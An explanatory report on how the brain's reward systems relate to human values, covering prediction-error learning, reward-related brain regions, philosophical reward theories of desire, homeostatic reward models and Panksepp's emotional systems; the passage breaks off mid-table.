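# How the Brain's Reward Systems Relate to Human Values

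## Reward, emotion and value: the terms and the brain regions

The brain's reward systems are networks of nerve cells that enable animals to learn what to seek and motivate them to seek it. People also have values in the everyday sense, which are the things they consider important in life, such as honesty, family or health. Neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about how far the reward systems can explain these values.

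A smoker who has just finished dinner craves a cigarette, but also sincerely values health and has told the children never to start. *Neuroeconomics* (Rangel, Camerer and Montague, 2008), a review of how brains make choices, uses the after-meal cigarette as an example of a habit, an action whose worth the brain has learned by repetition. The cigarette is a reward by any test of behaviour, since the smoker works for it and comes back for more. Yet the smoker would never list smoking among the things that matter in life, and would list health, which has very little influence on the choice after dinner. Are reward signals enough to make up a value, or must a person also understand what is rewarding and why it matters?

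### Two senses of "value"

Part of the difficulty is that "value" has more than one meaning. Brosch and Sander (2013), in *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making*, start from two dictionary senses, one of which is "the material or monetary worth of something". Economists and most neuroscientists who study choice use a version of this sense. They define an option's value as the benefit a person expects from choosing it, and they infer that value from the person's choices. If someone takes chocolate and leaves salad, they conclude that the person valued the chocolate more. Because the two differ in kind, with chocolate tasting better and salad being healthier, many of these researchers suppose that the brain converts unlike goods into a single neural quantity so that it can compare them. They usually call this quantity a "common currency", but this report uses the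 term "common scale".

The other sense of "value" is "one's judgment of what is important in life". Social psychologists study these values, which are part of a person's self-image and stay stable across situations. People appeal to them when asked for their reasons. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz has described ten such values that people in many cultures recognise, though they rank them differently. In this report, "personal value" means a value in this sense.

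An economist who watches the smoker light up will conclude that the smoker valued the cigarette more than abstaining at that moment. That is correct in the economic sense, but the smoker's personal value of health is unchanged. Brosch and Sander complain that research on economic value explains little about why people value what they do or why they differ. They hypothesize that personal values help determine the economic value of the options a person faces. If they are right, caring about health lowers the cigarette's economic value, but not always enough for the smoker to abstain.

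### Reward, feeling and the prediction error

No sense organ has receptors for reward, as eyes do for light. Schultz (2015) therefore argues in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* that researchers have to define rewards by the behaviour they produce. Pavlov's dog learned to salivate at a bell that came before food. Thorndike's cat happened to press a lever, got fed, and pressed it again. According to Schultz, rewards produce learning, attract approach and choice, and can give pleasure. Researchers can measure the first two functions in any animal that moves. Pleasure is much harder to measure because, as Schultz acknowledges, nobody knows exactly what another person feels, and a monkey's feelings are even harder to know.

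Here, "reward" means an outcome that an animal will work for and learn from, whether or not the animal enjoys it. A "reward signal" is brain activity that indicates a reward, or how far the reward departed from what the animal expected. The usual word for feeling is "affect", which varies in how pleasant it is (its valence) and in how aroused the person is. Many researchers also separate wanting, the motivation to get a reward, from liking, the pleasure of receiving it, because the two depend on partly separate brain mechanisms.

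Emotion has no agreed definition. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls proposes that emotions are states that rewards and punishers elicit. In *Limbic Structures, Emotion, and Memory*, Rolls (2017) defends this definition partly by arguing that exceptions are hard to think of. The definition is convenient for laboratory work because experimenters can look for emotion wherever the brain registers reward value. But it also settles by definition whether an emotion needs anything beyond reward and punishment, such as a concept of what has happened, which others regard as an open question.

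The reward function is a rule that fixes how rewarding each outcome is. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, illustrate it with a child in a kitchen. The child believes that opening the fridge leads to chocolate with probability 0.9, which is knowledge about means. The reward function assigns a number to each outcome as an end, perhaps 10 for the chocolate and 0 for merely standing in the kitchen. Part of this rule presumably evolved. *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (2022) points out that nothing in the environment, even food or water, comes with a value attached, so the animal has to evaluate it internally. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014) proposes that the basic reward of an outcome is its approximate ability to restore the body's internal balance. Water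 is then worth a lot to a thirsty animal and little after a long drink.

Learned value is a forecast, the future reward that the brain predicts from a situation, an object or an action. The forecast improves whenever events prove it wrong. Bech, Crochet and colleagues (2023), in *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, give the standard formula for the size of the mistake, the reward prediction error, which comes from a branch of computer science known as reinforcement learning:

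δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward received at this moment, V(now) is the learned value of the present situation, and V(next) is the learned value of the situation that follows. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner then corrects the old forecast by a fraction α of the error, the learning rate:

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

Suppose a tone always comes just before a sip of juice worth 1, nothing of value follows the juice (so V(next) is 0), and the learning rate is 0.1. On the first trial the tone's learned value is 0, so the error is 1 − 0 = 1 and the value rises to 0.1. On the second trial the error is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the value rises by a tenth of that, to 0.19. On the third the error is 0.81 and the value reaches 0.271. Each trial closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the value is about 0.65 after ten trials and about 0.99 after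 forty-four, when the juice causes almost no error. If the experimenter instead withholds the juice on the fourth trial, the error is −0.271 and the value falls to about 0.244.

The term γV(next) lets a cue gain value from a later cue that already predicts reward. Suppose that after the third trial a light begins to come on before the tone. No juice arrives between the light and the tone, but the tone already has a value of 0.271. With γ set to 1, the error when the tone starts is therefore 0.271, and the light acquires a value of about 0.027. Older learning rules, which made one correction per trial by comparing the prediction with the reward received, cannot pass value back to earlier cues in this way.

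V is a single number, so it doesn't indicate whether the reward was juice, money or applause. The reward function, not the learning rule, determines what counts as a reward and has to supply r.

The reward function and learned value are harder to tell apart in an animal than in theory. Rigoli and Lennon describe an experiment in which rats saw a visual cue before they got sugar water. The experimenters then spoiled the sugar water by pairing it with lithium chloride, which links it to sickness, and afterwards offered the rats a lever that produced the cue but no food. The rats pressed it repeatedly. Rigoli and Lennon conclude that the cue had become an end in itself, effectively a new entry in the reward function. But the behaviour is also consistent with the formula without a new entry. The cue acquired its V while the sugar water was still good, and if the rats never met the cue together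 with the spoiled sugar water, that V stayed high. A lever press that leads to a high-V situation produces a positive error, so the rats keep pressing. On this account, the rats were acting on an outdated forecast, and their pressing should fade as the cue keeps appearing without food. It should last if the cue is an end in itself, but repeated pressing in one test phase is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The same ambiguity arises when people pursue money or praise.

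### The main brain regions

Rolls arranges the regions of the monkey and human brain in three tiers. In the first, the brain identifies an object, such as a loaf of bread, regardless of its value. Cells along the underside of the temporal lobe, at the side of the head, respond to an object wherever its image falls on the retina and whatever its size. The front of this lobe, called the anterior temporal lobe, lies roughly behind the temple. Many researchers associate it with general knowledge of what things are, such as knowing that bread is a food, that someone baked it and that it goes stale. *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (Imam, Kielo and colleagues, 2026) also places representations of faces, scenes, words and concepts in the human temporal lobe.

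The second tier, where value is first represented, includes the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), at the base of the frontal lobes just above the eye sockets. Rolls holds that OFC cells represent the reward value of things, and part of the evidence comes from experiments in which an animal eats one food until it is full. In people, activity towards the middle of the OFC rises with how pleasant they say a taste or touch is, and activity towards its outer side rises with how unpleasant they say it is.

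The amygdala, an almond-shaped cluster deep in the temporal lobe, helps to attach value to sights and sounds that previously had none. Popular writing calls it the brain's "fear centre". *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (2022), by a neuroscientist whose experiments others had cited in support of that idea, rejects it and distinguishes the circuits that control defensive behaviour from the conscious feeling of fear. Rolls adds that in primates the OFC has taken over much of what the amygdala does in other animals. He also reports an argument that most of the primate OFC has no counterpart in rodents. Much of the experimental evidence on reward comes from rats and mice, so if that argument is right, findings about the rodent "OFC" apply only partly to people.

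The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) adjoins the OFC on the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes. It receives input from the OFC, and its activity grows with the difference in value between the options. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) treats this pattern as a sign that a region takes part in deciding. Many imaging researchers don't separate the two regions this way. Brosch and Sander, for instance, describe "VMPFC/OFC" as one area whose activity tracks how much an option is worth to the chooser.

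Below the cortex, the hypothalamus sits at the base of the brain above the pituitary gland. Some of its cells respond to signs of hunger, such as the body's use of glucose or the stretch of the stomach, and the value of a stimulus can affect hormones and heart rate through it. The midbrain dopamine neurons are in two neighbouring clusters at the top of the brainstem, the substantia nigra and the ventral tegmental area. They send fibres to the striatum, a large structure deep in each hemisphere. The ventral tegmental area mainly supplies its lower part, the ventral striatum or nucleus accumbens. On the leading account, bursts of activity in these neurons signal prediction errors, though what dopamine signals remains in dispute. Dopamine probably strengthens whichever inputs to striatal cells were active just before the reward, as Bech and colleagues describe, which makes the action that led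 to the reward more likely next time.

### The rise and decline of the "limbic system"

Textbooks have often grouped several of these regions under the name "limbic", from the Latin for border. Thomas Willis used the word in 1664 for the rim of cortex around the brainstem, and in 1878 Paul Broca described a "great limbic lobe", which he thought was mainly involved in smell. The link with emotion owes most to James Papez. In 1937 he described a loop that runs from the hippocampus to the mammillary bodies (part of the hypothalamus), then to the thalamus, the cingulate cortex and back to the hippocampus. He proposed that emotion arises as activity passes around this loop. Part of his evidence was that rabies, which causes anxiety and fits of rage, appeared to affect mainly the hippocampus and the cerebellum.

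Paul MacLean took up the idea in Boston in the late 1940s. According to *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands* (2025), a history of electrical brain stimulation, his interest began with the odd mixtures of emotion and bodily sensation in some of his epileptic patients. He added the amygdala and other structures to Papez's loop and named the result the limbic system. Later he placed it in the middle of a "triune brain", between a reptilian part and a recent mammalian one. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (2022) quotes his description of the three parts as "interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence and memory.

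Few specialists now defend the triune story. As Imam and colleagues point out, all vertebrates share the same basic brain divisions, and evolution did not add a new layer on top. The idea of the limbic system has lasted longer, but anatomists have found three faults with it. First, its connections do not form Papez's loop. Bubb, Kinnavane and Aggleton (2017) show in *Hippocampal–diencephalic–cingulate networks for memory and emotion* that most of the structures in the loop connect with one another directly and in both directions. Second, its structures do not share a single function. Those Papez chose now appear to matter mainly for memory and navigation, while the evidence on emotion points to the OFC and the amygdala. Rolls concludes that there are two systems, which differ in their connections and kinds of computation. Third, after decades of use, there is still no agreed list of which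 structures belong to the limbic system, as *Imaging the Limbic System in Parkinson's Disease* (2022) acknowledges.

The best recent evidence that the old grouping was partly right comes from Imam and colleagues, who compared the brains of 182 mammal species to see which parts are larger or smaller than expected from the size of the rest of the brain. The hippocampus, amygdala, septum and smell regions tend to be larger than expected in the same species (the correlation between the hippocampus and the smell regions is 0.46), and species with relatively large smell regions tend to have a relatively small neocortex (−0.63). An armadillo's hippocampus is twice the predicted size. But the researchers' explanation has little to do with emotion. They propose that these parts share a style of wiring suited to smells and memories. Their limbic system also leaves out the cingulate cortex, where Papez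 thought people experience emotion. The findings therefore don't support the popular idea that a feeling brain lies beneath a thinking one.

### What each method can prove

Most knowledge of these regions comes from a few methods, which support conclusions of different strength. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen while a person does a task. Researchers usually compare two tasks that they hope differ in a single mental step, and attribute the difference in activity to that step. Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018), in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, explain that this can fail because an added step may change the others or just demand more attention. Experimenters can also use activity in the regions that track economic value to predict which of two items a person will choose, at least when the person values one much more than the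 other. But this doesn't show that the activity causes the choice, a weakness usually called the "causality gap" (*The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, 2023).

Recording from single cells is far more precise but covers far less of the brain. Schultz describes recording from thousands of neurons, one at a time over many years, in monkey brains that contain more than two billion. Such recordings in animals have found responses to reward mainly in the striatum and the OFC, according to *Brain activations associated with anticipation and delivery of monetary reward* (2021), though cells elsewhere respond too. These findings are still correlations, so a cell whose firing tracks the value of juice perfectly may contribute nothing to the choice of juice.

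To show that a brain region contributes causally to an ability, researchers have to interfere with the region or study people in whom it is damaged. The patient H.M. lost most of the hippocampus on both sides to surgery and could afterwards form hardly any new memories. In a single case like this, the damage might simply make every hard task harder, so researchers look for a double dissociation. *Methods matter* (2018), a primer on these techniques, describes this as a pattern in which damage in one place impairs ability A and spares B, while damage in another place impairs B and spares A. Even this evidence is limited, because injuries follow blood vessels rather than the borders of regions, patients may have had problems beforehand, and the brain reorganises itself afterwards. Different systems can also produce the same behaviour, so a person who loses one region may manage with another.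 Genon and colleagues report that, for this reason, the field has largely given up hope of finding a single area for each mental function that is both necessary and sufficient for it.

Drugs allow controlled experiments in healthy people, but these don't show precisely where in the brain the drug acts. *Influence of Dopaminergically Mediated Reward on Somatosensory Decision-Making* (2009) reports one with three groups of ten volunteers. Those who took levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, showed a larger difference in ventral striatum activity between reward and no reward than those on placebo. The same comparison in the OFC fell short of significance (p = 0.07). So extra dopamine changes the brain's response to reward, but it could have acted in many places, because dopamine fibres reach the entire human cortex. In mice, experimenters can now be more precise, using light to make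 only dopamine neurons fire. Bech and colleagues describe mice that learned to press a lever for this stimulation, some of which kept pressing even when each press also brought a foot shock. This is strong evidence that the stimulation caused the behaviour, but it gives no direct information about what the mice felt.

### What produces a value and what it consists of

Even perfect evidence about what caused a value would not show what kind of mental state it is. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that a serf in medieval France, after years of seeing the local lord punish disobedience, came to value obedience for its own sake. Even if that is what happened, the serf might now have a high learned value attached to obeying, a feeling of unease at the thought of disobeying, or a judgement that serfs ought to obey lords, since the same history could produce any of these.

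Evidence from lesions and drugs cannot by itself settle what a value is. If damage to the vmPFC left someone able to recite a principle but no longer moved by it, we would conclude that acting on the principle had depended on that tissue. A theorist who thinks values are judgements would say the patient still had the value but had lost the motivation to act on it, while one who thinks values are motivations would say the value was gone. They would agree about what happened in the brain and disagree only about whether "value" refers to the judgement or the motivation, which normally occur together in a healthy person.

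The requirement that a person "understand" what is rewarding can be weak or strong. The weakest version is outcome representation, which means that the brain represents which thing is rewarding. Rangel and colleagues describe a rat that has learned to press a lever for food and is then fed until it is full. If the rat has outcome representation, its behaviour depends on a stored link between the lever and food, so the lever loses its value as soon as food does. If the rat is acting on habit, without outcome representation, the lever keeps the value it had in training, and the rat presses for food it does not want. Schultz treats outcome representation as necessary for desire, because a desire has to be about something.

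To have grasp, a person must also know what makes the thing good for them. Suppose two neighbours take a walk every evening, and both sleep better for it. The first knows that the walk helps her sleep, so on a wet night she climbs the stairs at home for half an hour instead. The second just feels like going out. Both have outcome representation, since each has the walk in mind as the thing to seek, but only the first has grasp.

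Endorsement, the most demanding reading, means judging something worthwhile under a general idea or principle. The smoker endorses health in this sense, and the same idea that counts against the cigarette also counts in favour of vaccinating the children and fastening a seat belt. The smoker may have everything short of endorsement towards the cigarette, including full knowledge that it will end the restlessness of nicotine withdrawal. Experimenters can test a rat for outcome representation by giving it a large meal, but to test for endorsement they have to study people, because they need subjects who can state a principle and apply it to a new case.

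## The view that to value something is for the brain to treat it as a reward

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder argues that to want something is to have a brain that treats it as a reward. He set out this "reward theory of desire" in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and later developed it with Nomy Arpaly. Their book *In Praise of Desire* (2014) bases an account of good character on it. If they are right, the brain's reward signals are nearly enough for a person to value something, though their theory is strictly about desire.

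Arpaly and Schroeder define desiring a state of affairs P, such as a daughter's being well, as "to constitute P as a reward". Pober (2024) quotes this definition in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* and explains that a reward here is whatever triggers reinforcement learning. The definition covers only intrinsic desires, which are desires for things people want for their own sake. Wanting a bus ticket in order to visit a friend is an instrumental desire. Arpaly and Schroeder think instrumental desires need no theory of their own, because they follow from intrinsic desires and beliefs. They are also more interested in standing desires, which people keep while they are asleep, than in momentary urges, such as the urge to get something from the fridge.

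### Three roles and one system

A desire normally moves people to act, inclines them to joy when they get what they want and sorrow when they don't, and opens them to learning from reward. Schroeder explains in *Desire* (2006) that philosophers disagree about which of these belong to the nature of desire and which are only its normal consequences.

Most philosophers hold that to want something is to be disposed to act to get it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nora counts as wanting tea because she is disposed to get herself some, and her warm thoughts about tea are incidental. Schroeder objects that intentions and habits also move people to act. Warren Quinn illustrates the problem with "Radioman," who turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He is disposed to act, yet it seems wrong to say that he wants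 the radios on.

Other philosophers explain desire in terms of pleasure. Schroeder's first reply is that in mild depression pleasure seems to fade more than desire does. A depressed father may get little joy from his children's successes and still want them to succeed. Because this is an intuition rather than a finding, Schroeder's case depends mostly on the neuroscience.

Schroeder begins with the causal role that people associate with desire and looks for whatever plays that role in the brain. If a single natural kind plays it, he concludes that desire is that kind. A natural kind is a grouping that is useful for scientific explanation and prediction. The search can fail if a word covers more than one kind. "Jade" turned out to refer to two different minerals, and Paul Griffiths has argued that "emotion" likewise covers at least two kinds of state.

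Schroeder thinks that desire, unlike jade, is a single kind of thing. A review of the 2004 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the model. Representations of outside objects in the cortex, and of the body's needs in the hypothalamus, send signals to the midbrain dopamine neurons, which then broadcast a general reward signal. In the striatum, this signal helps to select the current action and, over time, to form habits. It also creates new desires through learning. When it reaches the perigenual anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, it normally causes pleasure. Reward, action and pleasure therefore all depend on one system, in which the reward signal comes before the other two. That is why Schroeder makes reward the essence of desire and treats action and pleasure as effects that a desire usually has but could lack.

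The reviewer considers the account of learning and action well supported, at least as a first approximation, but not the account of pleasure. By the reviewer's reading, the studies Schroeder cites do not claim that pleasure arises in this part of the cingulate, and patients with cingulate damage have unstable and sometimes stronger emotions, whereas Schroeder's account predicts a loss of feeling. The account also has trouble with expected pleasures, because people enjoy a warm bath that is exactly as nice as they expected, even though it produces no prediction error. If pleasure has a partly separate basis, the reward system plays only two of the three roles, those in learning and action.

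The evidence on action also leaves open where desires arise. Arpaly and Schroeder note that people with Parkinson's disease, whose dopamine system is damaged, lose motivation to act. A review of *In Praise of Desire* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* adds the case of rats engineered to have no working dopamine system, which starve unless someone feeds them or stimulates them with caffeine. But as the reviewer notes, these cases show only that desires need dopamine to become actions. Some desires could still arise elsewhere in the brain and pass through the dopamine system on their way to behaviour.

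### Two objections to the argument

Another objection in the review of the 2004 book is that Schroeder blurs two meanings of "reward". In everyday use, a reward is something that a person deserves or has worked for, and it changes behaviour because the person expects another one for doing the same again. In experimental psychology, a reward is a cause of reinforcement, which needs no foresight or even awareness. The reviewer thinks Schroeder's argument depends on confusing the two. On this reading, learning theory explains what a reward is in the psychologist's sense, and a reward in the everyday sense is something one desires, so learning theory must explain what desire is. The conclusion doesn't follow if "reward" has a different meaning in each premise.

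Arpaly and Schroeder can answer by using "reward" only in its technical sense. They imagine Juan, an inexperienced dancer, who steps back as his partner approaches. The partner smiles and the dance goes on smoothly. The smile is a reward if Juan's brain responds to it with a positive learning signal, even though nobody has given him a prize. The natural-kind argument doesn't need the everyday meaning of "reward" either, because in it they start from what desires do and then look for the system responsible. This answer seems to me good enough to save the logic, but it makes the theory depend entirely on whether the reward system does what desires do, and the evidence for that is weak in the case of pleasure.

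Hartner (2014), in *From desire to subjective value*, objects to the whole project of finding desire in the brain, and gives Schroeder's 2004 book as an example of it. Neuroscientists who study choice explain it by "subjective value", which they define as the average firing rate of particular groups of cells whose activity predicts what an animal will choose. They took this idea and the hypothesis of a common scale from economics, and never needed the everyday notion of desire.

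Hartner then considers two ways to fit desire back in. If desire is subjective value, saying that someone acted because of a desire explains very little, since every option has some subjective value, including the ones the person turns down. If desire is instead utility, the quantity that economists infer from choices, then desires should always predict choices. But people don't always do what they most want, and in some experiments their choices break the rules of utility theory.

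Schroeder can avoid both problems, because he identifies desire with a state that produces learning signals and treats its influence on action as usual but inessential. Someone who fails to do what they most want is therefore no counterexample. Saying that a diner who took the chocolate also wanted the salad is informative too, since the two desires can differ in strength. However, this reply doesn't refute Hartner's more modest claim that desires have no place in the scientific explanation of choice, which doesn't require them to be unreal. Researchers can predict choices well without the word "desire", so Schroeder and Arpaly have to show that it is useful elsewhere, as they try to do for praise and blame.

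### What the brain has to represent

A theory of desire based on learning signals leaves room for understanding, because it requires the brain to represent outcomes. According to Schroeder, to have a standing desire for something is to be organised so that representations of it, when they occur, help to produce reward signals. Pober compares this to a light bulb with a switch. The thought or sight of the thing works the switch, and the learning signal is the light coming on. A brain that could not represent the thing would have no switch. Schroeder adds that people can desire anything they can perceive or believe, so the object of a desire can be as abstract as everybody being treated with respect.

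But the theory doesn't require people to understand, or even know, what they want. Pober illustrates this with Marge, who has never tasted frog legs and is sure she will hate them. She tries them out of politeness and loves them. Since her brain treated the taste as a reward, the theory implies that she already desired it. A defender can say that she had always desired things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Schroeder accepts that people have desires they have never noticed.

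Homer is a harder case for the theory. He loved Milky Way bars as a child, and when he buys one as an adult his mouth waters, but he finds it far too sweet. Because he gets no reward, the theory implies that he didn't want the bar, though perhaps he wanted the taste he remembered. Pober finds this implausible. Arpaly and Schroeder link desire to r in the prediction-error formula, the reward received, but Pober proposes linking it to V, the reward the brain predicts. Homer's V was high and his r was low, so on Pober's view he wanted the bar and it disappointed him.

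Pober's main argument is that a desire has to get someone to pursue a thing before they have it, when the brain has only a prediction of reward. Arpaly and Schroeder had considered basing desire on such predictions but rejected the idea because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content, such as that it will be sunny tomorrow, and differ in what one should do with it. If it rains, I should give up the belief, but I have no such reason to give up the wish. I think Pober has the better account of motivation, but it has a drawback. Because predictions can be wrong, on the revised theory people can strongly desire things that their reward systems would not reward them for getting.

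### Where rewards come from

None of this explains why anything is a reward in the first place. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin offer an answer for bodily needs in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. The body has set points, which are ideal levels for variables such as glucose and temperature. "Drive" is the distance between the body's present state and those set points, and reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces it:

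D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

reward = D(before) − D(after)

Here h₁ is the present level of the first variable and h₁* is its set point, and n and m are numbers that determine how steeply drive rises with distance. If only one variable matters and n is twice m, drive is the square of the distance. Take a set point of 10 and a portion of food that raises the level by 3:

| Level before eating | Drive before | Level after eating | Drive after | Reward |
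|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 7 | 9 | 27 |
| 8 | 4 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 13 | 9 | −9 |

The same food is worth nine times as much at level 4 as at level 8, and it is a punishment to an animal that needs no food. At level 8, a smaller portion of 2 units would be worth 4, more than the full portion, because it doesn't exceed what the animal needs. Earlier models multiplied the amount of food by the animal's deprivation, so a larger portion was always better. Keramati and Gutkin suggest testing the two predictions against each other.

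Needs can also interfere with one another. With n = 4 and m = 2, an animal that is 2 units short of water and lacks nothing else has a drive of 4, and drinking 2 units is worth 4. If it is also 2 units short of food, its drive starts at about 5.7 and falls to 4, so the same drink is worth only about 1.7. This fits experiments in which one need weakens the appetite for something else, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

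Keramati and Gutkin prove that if an animal discounts later rewards, maximising its rewards under this definition also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time. Without discounting, the rewards and punishments along the way cancel out, so the total depends only on the animal's starting and final states. An animal that nearly starved and then recovered would score the same as one that had stayed well fed.

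The model also explains how animals deal with a disturbance before it happens. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. In the model, warming up early is rewarding because the small deviation it causes prevents a larger one later.

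However, relieving a need is not enough to produce reward. Thirsty animals quickly learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Animals will also work for saccharin, though it has no calories. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain calculates reward by using taste and smell to estimate what food or drink will do for the body. The brain would then estimate that water delivered to the stomach does nothing, and would overestimate what saccharin does. This proposal fits Schroeder's theory well, because it makes reward depend on how the brain represents a thing and not only on what the thing does.

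The model accounts less easily for overeating, so Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, for very tasty food. If T is 10, the portion that was worth −9 at the set point is now worth 1, and the animal keeps eating. But the set points don't predict how large T should be, so for such foods the model describes overeating without really explaining it in terms of need.

Schroeder also appeals to set points to argue that the desire for food is instrumental. Because it comes and goes with appetite, he sees it as a means to satisfying an unconscious intrinsic desire for bodily balance. The *Notre Dame* reviewer objects that a hungry child reaching for a roll surely wants the roll for its own sake. I agree, and the homeostatic model is compatible with this. Bodily balance can explain why the brain treats the roll as a reward even if the child has no desire for balance.

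Something similar might explain why people care about money, friendship or honesty. Learning may be part of the explanation, since money can acquire value by predicting food and shelter. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, also discuss a proposal that people's financial goals act as set points. They cite recent evidence that circuits in the hypothalamus track an animal's social state and signal it to dopamine regions much as they do for bodily needs. The social evidence is promising, but the comparison with money is strained. Drive rises on both sides of a set point, so a windfall that took someone past their savings goal would count as a punishment. It is also hard to see what the set point for honesty would be.

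### Whether the reward function contains a person's deepest values

If people learn most of what they value from a small set of innate rewards, perhaps those rewards are their real values. The philosopher Butlin (2021) considers this idea in *AI alignment and human reward*, while asking which human values AI systems should learn to promote. He counts only the innate part of the reward function, which in a normal person would include positive rewards for food, sex and some kinds of social contact, and negative ones for injury and illness. It would exclude ice cream, books and particular friendships, because people have to learn to value them. Butlin argues that the reward function describes a person's most fundamental values, in the sense that people learn their other values from it, and what they learn depends on their circumstances.

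Butlin proposes that a set of values is a good guide to what benefits someone only if a life that scored highly by those values would be good for that person. If people need real friends and family to get high levels of social reward, a high-reward life would include plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering. It might lack knowledge, achievement and the development of one's abilities, which many philosophers count among the things that make a life go well. But people seem to explore, play and learn for the sake of it, and some researchers explain this by proposing that progress in learning is itself rewarding. If so, a high-reward life would include at least some of these goods too.

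He has three doubts. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward reaches the learner from outside, but an animal's brain has to generate its own. Andrew Barto concludes that the true learner is a sort of homunculus inside the mind. In that case, someone could give a person a high-reward life just by stimulating their brain.

The relation between pleasure and reward is also uncertain. If pleasure is the reward, any very pleasant life is high in reward, even one spent in Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that gives people convincing experiences of a life they aren't living. Many philosophers think such a life would not be good. If pleasure is only a signal of reward, or one reward among several, a very pleasant life isn't necessarily high in reward.

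Finally, people may not have a single reward function. They probably use several learning systems, and these could have different reward functions. Reinforcement learning might be the wrong model of how people come to value things, in which case they may have no reward function.

The first two doubts threaten the favourable result of Butlin's test, because that result assumes that only real friends provide social reward. If a good enough imitation produces the same reward, a life among imitations would score just as well. What comes first in learning also need not be what matters most. A woman may have come to love a particular friend because company is innately rewarding, and still care far more about that friend than about company.

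### Desires and personal values

Arpaly and Schroeder come closest to a theory of personal values in their account of good will, which they define as an intrinsic desire for what is right or good, conceived in the right way. They apply it to Huckleberry Finn, who protects Jim, a man escaping slavery, although he thinks of Jim as someone's property and wants people to respect property. They think Huck deserves praise because he is moved by a desire that everybody be treated with respect. The review of their book points out that he wouldn't deserve praise if he only wanted never to hand over a friend, since that isn't always right. Whether he deserves praise therefore depends on how he represents the outcome he wants. Such a representation can give a desire moral content even when the person doesn't endorse the action the desire leads to.

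Many intrinsic desires are not personal values, though. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory covers the desire for one's football team to win as well as the desire for a loved one to be well. A fan may badly want the win without ever thinking of it as important in life. Perhaps a personal value is an intrinsic desire that the person also recognises as important and appeals to when giving reasons. But then the reward system supplies only the desire, and the value also depends on the person's judgement.

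Koi notes in *Review of In Praise of Desire* that on this theory the strength of a desire need not match how much someone values its object, so an addict can value sobriety more than the drug and still take the drug. Arpaly and Schroeder think addiction is a partial excuse. Most of us would condemn a parent who left small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine, but not quite as harshly as one who did it to watch a football match. They argue that the addict's behaviour makes the desire look stronger than it is, because habit accounts for some of the behaviour and the drug makes the brain predict far more reward than it will get. Pober's revision removes the part of this excuse that relies on prediction, because if desires are predictions of reward, an inflated prediction is a strong desire.

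The reviewer of the 2014 book isn't convinced by the excuse either, and suggests that cravings are just what strong, unsatisfied desires are like. The reviewer proposes instead that there are two kinds of desire, one from reward learning and the other from judgements about what would be best, and that the second kind may guide self-control. If that is right, desire is like jade after all, one name for two different things. The reviewer also worries that Arpaly and Schroeder's view makes everyone an egoist who acts only for their own reward. That seems mistaken to me. If a mother's brain treats her daughter's recovery as a reward, what she wants is the recovery, not the learning signal in her own head.

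Koi mainly objects that the theory gives no way to distinguish authentic desires from inauthentic ones. Reward learning adapts people's desires to their surroundings, even bad ones, and the reward system works the same way whether the resulting desire is authentic or not. The problem would be more obvious if a surgeon implanted a desire by stimulating someone's dopamine neurons whenever they thought of a certain brand of car. Once the person had learned the association, the theory would imply that they had a desire like any other.

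Koi also suggests that Arpaly and Schroeder could accept the result and reply that authenticity either doesn't matter or depends on facts other than the nature of desire. This is reasonable for desire, since people do really want things that advertising or poverty has taught them to want. It is less satisfying for personal values, which are part of how people see themselves. The medieval serf who learned obedience from the lord's punishments may really want to obey. But whether obedience is one of the serf's own values may depend on how the desire arose and whether the serf would still accept it after learning its origin, and we couldn't determine either from a recording of the serf's reward signals.

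## The view that values are feelings

For Schroeder, desires usually cause pleasure but can exist without it. Other theorists hold that people value a friend, a meal or honesty because having it, losing it or just thinking about it feels good or bad. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp traced these feelings to circuits that all mammals inherit. The psychologist Amitai Shenhav argues that expected feelings drive all behaviour except reflexes and habits. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that pleasure and displeasure are the brain's way of representing how good or bad things are.

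### Panksepp's seven systems

In *The basic emotional circuits of mammalian brains*, Panksepp (2011) calls the most basic feelings "intrinsic brain value systems". An animal doesn't have to work out how well it is doing, because the feeling comes automatically with the event. He identified seven systems and wrote their names in capitals to distinguish the circuits from everyday emotions. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) summarises the behaviour and brain regions that go with each. The periaqueductal grey, which appears three times in that summary, is a region of the midbrain.

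| System | Behaviour | Main regions |
|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Exploring, and searching for food or shelter | Ventral tegmental area, nucleus accumbens |
| RAGE | Attacking a particular threat | Medial amygdala, medial hypothalamus, periaqueductal grey |
| FEAR | Freezing, then fleeing | Central amygdala, anterior and medial hypothalamus, periaqueductal grey |
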